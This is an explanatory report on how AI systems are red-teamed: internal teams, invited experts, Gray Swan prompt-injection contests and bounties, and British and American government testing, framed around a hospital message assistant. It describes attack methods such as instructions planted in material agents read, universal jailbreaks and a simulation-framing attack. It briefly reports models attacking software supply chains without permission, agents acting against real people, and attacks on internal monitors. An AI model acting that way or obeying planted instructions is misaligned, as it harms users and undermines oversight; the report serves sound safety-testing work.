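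Microsoft has a Responsible AI Council above the individual reviews, led by its president and its chief technology officer, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. The company also reports regularly to a committee of its board. Quarterly meetings can set policy, but they are too far apart to settle an argument about next week's launch, so a company also needs a named person who can decide within a day or two.

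The decision can also be to launch with limits. Browse with Copilot is a Microsoft feature that lets an AI system carry out tasks on websites. Microsoft says it tested the feature with realistic attacks, added several layers of protection and then launched it as a preview with user controls. The hospital could similarly start the assistant in one clinic and one language, without the power to book appointments. A red team without a veto may win such limits more easily than a postponement.

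### What testers say gets in the way

Interviews with testers can show whether managers listen to them, which an organisation chart cannot. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, and used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 people, six handled AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for specialist red-teaming firms and two worked on government projects.

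The most common complaint was that testing started too late. Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then a flaw in the basic design is expensive to correct, and the people who report it are unwelcome. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defenders ought to win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team found a way to pause the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system. The defenders could not repair the fault, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Both testers worked for outside firms, so hiring a contractor does not by itself solve the problem.

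Some teams had very narrow instructions. At a social media company, four testers divided a list of banned keywords among themselves and discussed little else. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Such a test would pass a draft that tells a patient with chest pain to rest until Monday, because each word is harmless on its own. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst.

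Closeness to the developers also narrowed what testers tried. One researcher said that testers who know how a model was trained look for the faults its training suggests, and become less inventive. Elsewhere, a manager told testers to avoid any attack already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That instruction rules out retests, as well as the simple attacks that so often work at Microsoft.

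Red teams were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns, who were badly placed to tell a senior engineer that a design was unsafe.

Ren and colleagues cannot say how common any of this is. They found participants through social networks and asked them to recommend others, which can bring in people who share an employer or a complaint. More than half had less than a year of experience, so they may have seen little of how managers reached decisions. The study relies on interviews, with no test records or release decisions to check them against, so it cannot show that a particular obstacle caused a team to miss a fault, or that one way of organising a team works better than another. Some of the pressures, such as government keyword lists, may also be specific to China. The interviews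 are most useful for suggesting questions to ask about any internal team.

### What insiders do well and where they fail

The great advantage of an internal team is that it can test early, see how the system works and have faults fixed between tests. Microsoft developed its small Phi language models through a "break-fix" cycle. Developers trained a model and measured its behaviour, the red team attacked it, and the developers used the results to prepare training data for the next version. Microsoft reports that after several cycles the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average.

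Testers of a later model, Phi-4 Multimodal, found that it inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. Adding an instruction not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. The company measured both rates itself, and the instruction protects only applications that include it. Still, an outside tester who saw only the finished model could not have had it retrained several times before release.

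Insiders can also trace a fault across products. When Microsoft confirms a reported problem in one AI service, it opens companion cases for other services that use similar models.

Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development. Early involvement would let testers ask whether the message assistant should be able to cancel appointments before anyone writes the code. But it also brings them closer to the developers, and the interviews suggest this makes testers less inventive. The hospital group can reduce this effect by having its testers swap applications for the last round before a launch. The new tester should start with only what an attacker would know, and get the internal documents later.

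A customer, regulator or journalist outside the company can look for signs that an internal team is failing:

| Failure | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|
| Pressure to release | The company reports severe findings, but no launch has ever moved or shrunk because of one |
| Late involvement | Testing dates fall just before launch, and every fix is a filter or an added instruction |
| Shared blind spots | Outsiders quickly find severe faults of a kind that the company's reports never mention |
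| Testing for compliance only | The categories tested match a regulator's list and include nothing specific to the product |
| Too few testers | Releases multiply while the number of tests stays flat |

None of these signs is conclusive. A company whose launches never slip may repair faults quickly, and outsiders will sometimes find a fault that any internal team would have missed. Several signs together are more worrying, especially if the company won't give dates. A large customer can ask for an example of a finding that changed a release, with the dates of the finding and the repair and the name of whoever approved the launch.

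### When a deployer cannot afford a team

A single small hospital cannot copy Microsoft. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar mismatch in the Microsoft Research podcast. Under British guidance, small businesses were once expected to defend themselves as if a hostile state were attacking. They could not have done so, and some struggled to pay their bills each month. Martin wants different standards for organisations of different sizes, but he admits that no country has found a good and easy answer for small ones.

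A small deployer, such as a hospital, can start by leaving out functions it cannot test. An assistant that only drafts replies needs far less testing than one that can also book appointments and renew prescriptions. The hospital should then name one person who can switch the assistant off without calling a meeting.

The hospital can also borrow testers from its own staff. Two nurses and an IT specialist who each spend six hours a quarter on testing would make about 180 attempts, at ten an hour. If they use realistic messages about emergencies, they have about an 84% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 such messages, and would almost certainly see one that occurs once in 20. But 180 attempts are too few to cover other harms or a second language as well, so the hospital should spend them all on missed emergencies and accept that it knows much less about the rest.

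The supplier has to do most of the remaining work. Before signing, the hospital can ask which version of the model the supplier tested, in which languages, and whether the tests included the full application or only the model. It can also ask who will fix faults the nurses find, and how soon. If the supplier has never tested the assistant in Turkish and the hospital has nobody who can, Turkish messages should go straight to a clinician without a draft.

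## Recruiting outside experts and the public

A hospital that has nobody to test its AI assistant in Turkish can hire a Turkish-speaking doctor for a few days and pay her even if she finds nothing. It could also put a copy of the assistant online and hold a contest to break it, in which people compete for a fixed sum and many win nothing. Or it could offer a bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who reports a serious fault, and pay only for the reports it accepts. These payment terms attract different people, who tend to find different faults.

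### Invited experts

OpenAI has invited outsiders to test its major models since DALL·E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how it does this. The company's own staff choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results. For each area they write down what could go wrong, who would suffer and who might cause it, and then look for people with matching experience. Their priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while misinformation and bias in images mattered more for DALL·E 3. They consider testers' age, gender, education, country and languages too. OpenAI has also recruited experts from various fields through an open call.

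Testers can receive an early version of the model without safeguards, or a later one with them. An early version shows how much harm the model could do at worst, and may reveal dangers that nobody had listed. But developers keep changing the model, so some of those findings will be out of date by release. A later version lets testers look for gaps in the safeguards. The hospital should give its Turkish-speaking doctor the whole assistant, with its instructions and an invented patient's chart, because the model alone would fail in other ways.

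OpenAI tells testers what the system can do, which safeguards it has, which risks to prioritise and how to record results. For exploratory work, it gives open-ended instructions. Some testers use the ordinary product, which shows them what users will see. Others use a programming interface, which lets them send many prompts by script. Some campaigns show several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps testers see whether a bad answer was a fluke.

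A report usually contains the prompt and answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff compare the report with company policy. Where no policy applies, they must write one or decide how the model should behave. They also turn some reports into automated tests. For DALL·E 3, they had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers', and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each forbidden request. Staff can reuse such tests on later versions, so they continue to benefit from a few days of an expert's work.

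An open search is well suited to finding faults that nobody has named yet. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies. A contest with a fixed list of targets would probably have had no category for this fault.

Experts can also judge answers that a layperson could not. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes specialists testing their own biological scenarios on a model that refuses nothing. They rated how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI calls this expert probing and distinguishes it from red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards.

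OpenAI offers to compensate all its outside assessors with money or free use of its models, and says the compensation never depends on the result. A tester who hopes for another invitation may still hesitate to embarrass the company. Ahmad and colleagues raise a different conflict of interest, that seeing models before anyone else can give testers a head start in their own research or business.

Ahmad and colleagues also warn that the method takes a lot of time and money, but they give no figures for testers, hours or languages. A hospital could follow the same steps but couldn't work out from the paper how much to budget. Developers could publish these three numbers in every system card, the document in which they report a model's tests at release. Without them, a customer can't tell whether "tested by outside experts" means five people for an afternoon or a hundred people for a month.

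### Timed competitions

In a red-teaming competition, the organisers choose the targets and the testers volunteer. In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the 44 simulated jobs that the organisers built for AI agents, each with tools, rules and a forbidden outcome that contestants had to bring about. One agent was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients, and contestants had to make it reveal the record of someone other than the current user.

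Contestants could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. The organisers hid the names of the 22 models and, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, released new targets every week. Software judged the entries first, and experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals. The organisers then made a benchmark from 4,700 strong attacks and also ran it against models that had not been in the contest.

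Contestants successfully attacked every model on every type of target. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The higher rate for planted instructions is a concern for an assistant that reads patients' attachments, which could contain them.

Later in 2025, Gray Swan ran a competition limited to planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios. In most of them, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal this to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' developers have since released newer ones, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for choosing a model.

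A deployer can't apply these rates to a finished product. The organisers made attacks easier by showing contestants the whole conversation and the exact action to trigger, which a real attacker would have to guess. They also made them easier by asking some vendors to switch off filters that would normally protect the model. But contestants had only one turn to succeed, while a patient who wanted to mislead the hospital's assistant could write again the next day.

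A contest reported in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) is closer to the hospital's case. Contestants sent emails to a simulated email assistant whose defences they knew. To win, an email had to come up when the assistant searched the mailbox, get past the defences and cause an action the user had not requested. The hospital could copy this design with invented patients, since strangers must not see real charts.

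After Gray Swan's contest on planted instructions, the organisers sent each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and the British and American institutes the full data. NIST, which houses the American institute, expects such data to improve its future tests. The organisers also published the test environment and offer to run the full set of attacks on request, so deployers that could not afford to run such a contest can still benefit from it.

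### What a valid finding costs

Since the DEF CON exercise of 2023, online contests have collected very large numbers of attempts. Gray Swan counted 100,000 in its first contest, in autumn 2024, and 1.8 million in the agent contest six months later. The prize money per valid attack was very low:

| | First contest, 2024 | Agent contest, spring 2025 | Planted instructions, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
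| Participants | 631 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Valid attacks | At most 10,000 | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $40,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per valid attack | At least $4.00 | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

(Gray Swan reports 10,000 submissions for the first contest but not how many of them passed.)

Many valid attacks exploit the same fault, so developers have far fewer faults to fix than there are attacks. The agent contest had 44 targets and 22 models, which make at most 968 combinations. Counting each combination as one finding raises the price to at least $177 per finding. Counting each target once, whichever model failed, raises it to about $3,900. The number of separate weaknesses may be smaller still. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, all telling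 the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel.

The cost per finding also rises as a system gets safer. In the contest on planted instructions, each attempt cost about 15 cents in prize money. At that price, a successful attack cost about $1.70 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $30 on Claude Opus 4.5. If a programme's cost per finding falls every year, the reason may be that the product it tests is getting worse.

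Prize money is also only part of the cost of a contest. The organisers had to design the scenarios, run the models and judge the entries, and the contestants did much of the work unpaid. Participants in the contest on planted instructions made an average of 585 attempts each. If each attempt took a minute, that is almost ten hours of work for an average of $86, and a few good contestants probably won much of the money.

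OpenAI offered a larger sum in August 2025, with a $500,000 prize pool for faults in two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Each valid finding would have cost $10,000 if the judges accepted 50, or $1,000 if they accepted 500. A finding in an open-weight model is worth less to users than the same finding in a hosted one. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) points out that OpenAI gave up the ability to enforce safeguards or withdraw the models. OpenAI can use the finding to improve its next model, but it cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

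Several large contests followed in 2026. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October with the "largest-ever prize pool". OpenAI's contest offered $500,000, so the claim can be true only of Gray Swan's own contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty on planted instructions, which Gray Swan ran with money from the AI developer Reflection and other companies. This may be the same event. Contestants in the bounty attacked agents in real use, so a deployer should learn more from their results than from attacks on a model without its filters.

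Recruiting many people does not always uncover faults in AI systems. The security company CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) offers $100,000 to players of an online game and says anyone who can type can take part. The company wants people to experience how someone manipulates an AI agent. This may produce better testers, but it doesn't find faults in a hospital's assistant.

### How instructions steer testers

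People often respond differently to the same problem when the wording changes, which psychologists call the framing effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this happens in red-teaming. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways. Some asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk, defined it and supplied complete examples of attacks.

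The researchers then ran an experiment using software in place of human testers. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people and adapted each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. For each version, a language model wrote 100 attacks and refined them with a fixed procedure, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced a usable result. A separate model judged whether each one had succeeded.

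| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad risk / narrower / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The last row combines types of harm for which more specific instructions had opposite effects. For physical harm, the success rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. One likely reason is that models are well trained to refuse the most notorious requests. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

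The researchers also estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target model by a factor of 1.31. Two teams that test the same model with different instructions could therefore report very different results. Feffer and colleagues conclude that reports should include the instructions, or at least describe them, because an attack success rate can't be interpreted without them.

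The effects of examples and definitions are less certain than the effect of specificity. The researchers varied the harm and the level of detail themselves, but each of the five original texts either had examples or did not, so something else about those texts could explain the difference. The experiment also involved no people, who can get bored, ask questions or ignore instructions. A higher success rate also doesn't mean that testers found a wider range of faults. Examples may raise the rate because testers imitate them, which would make examples a poor choice for a team looking for new faults.

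A hospital testing an AI system could give half of its outside testers only the instruction "find replies that could hurt a patient", and the other half a page on missed emergencies, with examples. If the two groups find different faults, the hospital needs both kinds of instructions.

### How prizes steer testers

Feffer and colleagues did not test prizes, so the evidence here comes from how contests work. The 2025 agent contest rewarded the total number of successful attacks, speed, and the first success against a target. Paying by number encourages contestants to reuse one good attack with slightly different wording. A prize for the first success gives them a reason to move on to a target that nobody has broken. The hospital wants coverage more than volume, so it would make sense to pay for the first valid finding in each cell of its grid and very little for the tenth.

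The standard of proof also affects which faults a contest records. In another contest, Gray Swan counted an attack only if it succeeded in several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. A lucky answer rarely counts under this rule, so contestants have to look for attacks that work reliably. But the rule also excludes occasional faults, which can still injure patients if the system has enough users.

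OpenAI's open-weight challenge paid for reports of previously unknown faults, such as deceiving users, deliberately underperforming in tests or leaking data through tools. Weedon welcomes the challenge but notes that it gave little attention to familiar harms, including misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. She also criticises OpenAI for not making clear which faults it already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. A contest that rewards only reports of new faults can leave well-known ones in place for years, because nobody earns anything by reporting them again.

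The layout of a competition's website can influence which models people attack. Dziemian and colleagues gave each contestant a different set of false model names and listed them alphabetically, so that the model at the top, which was selected by default, varied at random. Otherwise, one model might have received most of the attacks just because it came first.

### Who takes part

Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a crowd of more than 23,000 people who "think differently than any internal team" and draw on different cultures and languages. The crowd may be that diverse, but its size doesn't show which languages its members speak or what work experience they have. The reports on Gray Swan's two large contests of 2025 give the number of contestants but not their countries, languages or occupations.

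The published data suggest that a few people matter far more than the rest. Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results of the contest on planted instructions, which had only 464 participants. They identified five attack templates that worked across several scenarios with minimal changes, and four of these were each the work of a single person.

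This is a good argument for using a crowd, but it is separate from the argument for diversity. If the hospital had picked ten of the 464 contestants at random, it would have had only about an 8% chance of including any of those four people. An open contest finds them without the organiser having to know in advance who they are. Gray Swan (2025) also recruits through its contests and had hired more than ten contestants as contractors by June 2025.

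The attacks that win contests are also often general. The cloud company Lambda and researchers at Berkeley ran a competition and sorted 1,433 winning attacks into groups. According to Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a meaningful share had little to do with the agent's job. A fake approval that fools an expenses assistant can be reworded to make a supply agent order 50 times too much. A contestant who knows nothing about medicine may therefore find a real weakness in the message assistant, but is unlikely to notice that a fluent reply about a fever is dangerous for a patient on chemotherapy.

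Organisers who want a particular kind of diversity have to recruit for it, as Singapore did when it invited testers by country and language. They can also work with a partner whose members have the relevant skills or experience. For its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, a $100,000 contest on coding agents in late 2025, Gray Swan worked with the cybersecurity company Hack The Box because the tasks needed traditional hacking skills. A hospital would do better with a nurses' association or a patients' group. It should then ask entrants about their languages and occupations and publish the totals, so that others can check whether the entrants were as varied as it hoped.

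### Standing bounties and the gaps between contests

A contest can provide a great deal of testing in one month and none in the next. If a hospital's supplier replaces the model a week after the prizes are awarded, most of the results describe a system that no longer exists. Testers may also still be finding faults when a contest ends. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts until the contest closed, so another two weeks would probably have produced many more.

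Gray Swan has responded by repeating its contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* lists editions of the contest on planted instructions in late 2025, early 2026, and then April, June, July and August. The company has also run weekly challenges since June 2025. This shortens the gaps between contests, but each edition still covers only the scenarios and models the organisers include.

A standing bug bounty has no closing date, so anyone who finds a fault can report it on any day, including the day after an update. The company lists the products covered, the faults it will pay for, the proof it needs and the rewards. Staff try to reproduce each reported fault, judge its severity, pay the finder, and pass the report to the people who can repair it. After the repair, staff can ask the finder to test the product again.

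OpenAI opened such a bounty for AI-specific faults in March 2026, alongside an older one for conventional security holes. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI will pay for text that reliably hijacks another person's agent and makes it do harm or leak private data. General jailbreaks don't qualify, which keeps out many reports about rude or forbidden answers, but OpenAI has to find those faults in some other way. Anthropic also has a bounty for model safety, which it expanded in 2024. The organisers of the contest on planted instructions had some vendors switch off filters, which bounties like these can cover.

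According to Digital Applied's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty* (2026), a fault must be reproducible at least half of the time. This rule spares OpenAI's staff from investigating one-off answers, but it excludes some practical attacks. If a planted instruction works one time in five, an attacker who sends it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success. In the contest on planted instructions, even winning attacks did not always work when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

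A bounty offer stays open continuously, but people may not test the product continuously. If no reports arrive for three months, the product may be sound, or nobody may have looked. A contest platform records every attempt, so the organisers can calculate a success rate. Bounty hunters usually report only their successes, so the company doesn't know how many attempts failed, or in which languages. The company could give registered testers special accounts that log their attempts, and encourage more testing by raising the reward for a few weeks after each change of model. It could also pay a small fee for a well-documented test of a neglected cell, even if the test finds nothing.

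Reading the reports also costs money. Suppose a bounty on the message assistant brings in 200 reports a year, each report takes two hours to check, and ten turn out to be valid. Checking would take 400 hours, or 40 hours per valid finding, on top of any rewards the company pays. This would use a twelfth of the hospital group's three testers' combined working time for the year.

Epic is in a better position to run this bounty than any single hospital. It could keep one copy of the assistant online with invented patients, check each report once and send the fix to all its customers. The hospitals could share part of the cost and supply the nurses and doctors who judge whether a reply is dangerous. Each hospital would still have to test its own instructions and languages, because the people attacking Epic's copy won't see them.

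## Testing by governments

A government could in principle test a model once for a whole country, just as Epic could run one bounty for all the hospitals that use its software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, do most of the government testing of advanced models. Both concentrate on national security, so they are more likely to test whether a model helps someone make a weapon than whether it overlooks a sick patient.

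### What a state can add

Government testers may know things that a company's testers don't. A tester at OpenAI can see that a model answers a question about a pathogen, but may need secret information to judge how dangerous the answer is. In May 2026 CAISI said that its agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, and that experts from across the government can take part. AISI recruits some of its staff from the intelligence agencies, according to The New York Times.

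Publicly funded testers also do not depend on developers' fees. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded AISI, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Staff can still have conflicts of interest. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining.

A state could also demand access and order repairs, but Britain and the United States have mostly chosen not to. AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't learn how developers train their models. CAISI is no stronger, because no developer or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) points out.

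### How the British red team works

AISI began in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. The New York Times puts its staff at roughly 100. Staff below senior leadership earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger sums from AI companies.

The red team poses as an attacker and tries to get answers that the developer's own policy forbids. It looks for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the team's leader, Xander Davies (2025), contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once. The difference matters because a person planning serious harm would need many accurate answers. AISI therefore also checks that the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

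The New York Times watched four of the testers test a chatbot. The testers asked it for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used their own software to send it thousands of prompts, until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

The team passes its results to the developer, which tries to fix the faults and reports back. Davies says the team has worked this way with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and with Anthropic on classifiers that screen conversations for harmful content. AISI says its biosecurity work with the two companies has found dozens of vulnerabilities.

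When the team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request in the set. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that OpenAI had supplied those requests. Using OpenAI's requests is convenient because the company knows exactly what its safeguards should block, but it also lets the company influence what counts as a failure.

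AISI shares much of its work only with companies and certain government agencies. It has good reason not to publish working attacks, but this secrecy means outsiders often can't check whether a fix worked.

The team's work now goes beyond jailbreaks. In July 2026 AISI described attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. (AISI has also had to report an incident of its own, in which agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations.)

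### How long an attack takes

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) and Davies's talk give these comparisons:

| What AISI compared | Weaker case | Stronger case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
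| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

Testers broke the older model in the first row with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the newer model. Davies attributes the improvement to the companies' deliberate investment in measures such as extra classifiers and training, and doubts that models become harder to fool just by becoming more capable. In data from AISI's competition with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

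Davies calls attack time a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and one published jailbreak can cut it from seven hours to ten minutes. Testers' tools also improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers with such software may achieve more in an hour than they did in 2025, so a model that takes seven hours to break now may be considerably safer than one that took seven hours then.

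The New York Times reports that the team needed about six hours in 2026 to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Hacking is a different kind of harm from the biological misuse in the table, so this result doesn't show whether progress against biological misuse has continued. Seven hours is also less than a specialist's working day, and by December 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

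A hospital can't apply the seven-hour figure to its message assistant, because the strongest safeguards cover only a short list of catastrophic misuses. The same model may be jailbroken in ten minutes on a request outside that list. A patient trying to get another patient's record would probably face the weaker safeguards. The assistant could also miss an emergency without anyone trying to jailbreak it.

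### What the two institutes cost

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million and received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, and the chancellor confirmed the sum in his Budget. Neither AFP nor Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) gives the period the money covers. It would raise the annual budget by about 60% if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. The Budget also provides £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents.

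CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). Transformer puts CAISI's funding nearer to $15 million because it counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, which is almost nine times CAISI's regular funding, or about six times the total with the loan. AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer.

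A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources blame a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

The House science committee approved the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will have to provide the money separately. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) still put the centre's funding at $10 million a year.

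More money would help with recruitment. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to attract them for "tours of duty", which is also how some AISI staff describe their time in government. This may bring in good people, but they will leave, so an institute that relies on them has to keep records and tools that their successors can use.

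### CAISI still tests but publishes little

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* (2025) describes a plan to extend testing to smaller developers. These developers could have Scale AI, a private company, test a model once, and then choose whether to share the results with AI safety institutes around the world. Scale AI argued that without outside testers, governments would have to spend time and money building their own testing infrastructure.

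The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and continued its testing. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

The Commerce Department removed its web page about the new agreements the same month. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026), a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also said that testing continued internally.

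The order asks companies to give the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the rules for these reviews by August but has kept them confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Neither side has to publish the results or say that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted Astra.

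The halt has been only partial. In July, after the reported instruction, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, and NIST lists new CAISI guidance on preparing for incidents. But the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August.

The centre also lacks a permanent head. The White House removed one director in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear officials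 will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope the connection will bring the centre more influence and money.

Transformer reports that the American institute, CAISI, had little say when the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It also notes that the developers' safety documents for those models and for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute, AISI, and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing, since classified findings wouldn't appear there, but it does mean a hospital choosing a model can learn more from AISI than from CAISI.

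### The dispute over British access

AISI's larger budget doesn't guarantee it access to models for testing. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. But AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to that model, and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed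 the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026).

In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* (2026) treats this as a reversal of American policy, a change Narayan had lobbied for. He did not name all the models, so it isn't clear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. According to The Indian Express, he also told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

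AISI has its access back for now, but keeping it requires the consent of the developers and the US government. Even if AISI eventually receives a model, a review in Washington could use up the weeks before release, when faults are easiest to fix.

### Programmes closer to actual use

A few public programmes have tested AI systems in settings more like the hospital's. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, held a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia as part of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The testers attacked four systems, including Meta's Llama model and a tool that generates video avatars. MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as leaking private data. They also found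 that parts of NIST's own risk framework were hard to apply, and NIST could have used this finding to improve the framework.

NIST completed a report near the end of the Biden administration but had not published it by August 2025, reportedly because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. The government's July 2025 AI plan nevertheless called for a similar hackathon.

The US defence department ran the exercise closest to the hospital's problem, also with Humane Intelligence. It announced in January 2025 that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had compared three language models in two uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The department called the exercise a pilot and planned to use the findings to build benchmarks for judging future suppliers. Those benchmarks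 could remain in use after the exercise, though they would cover only known faults.

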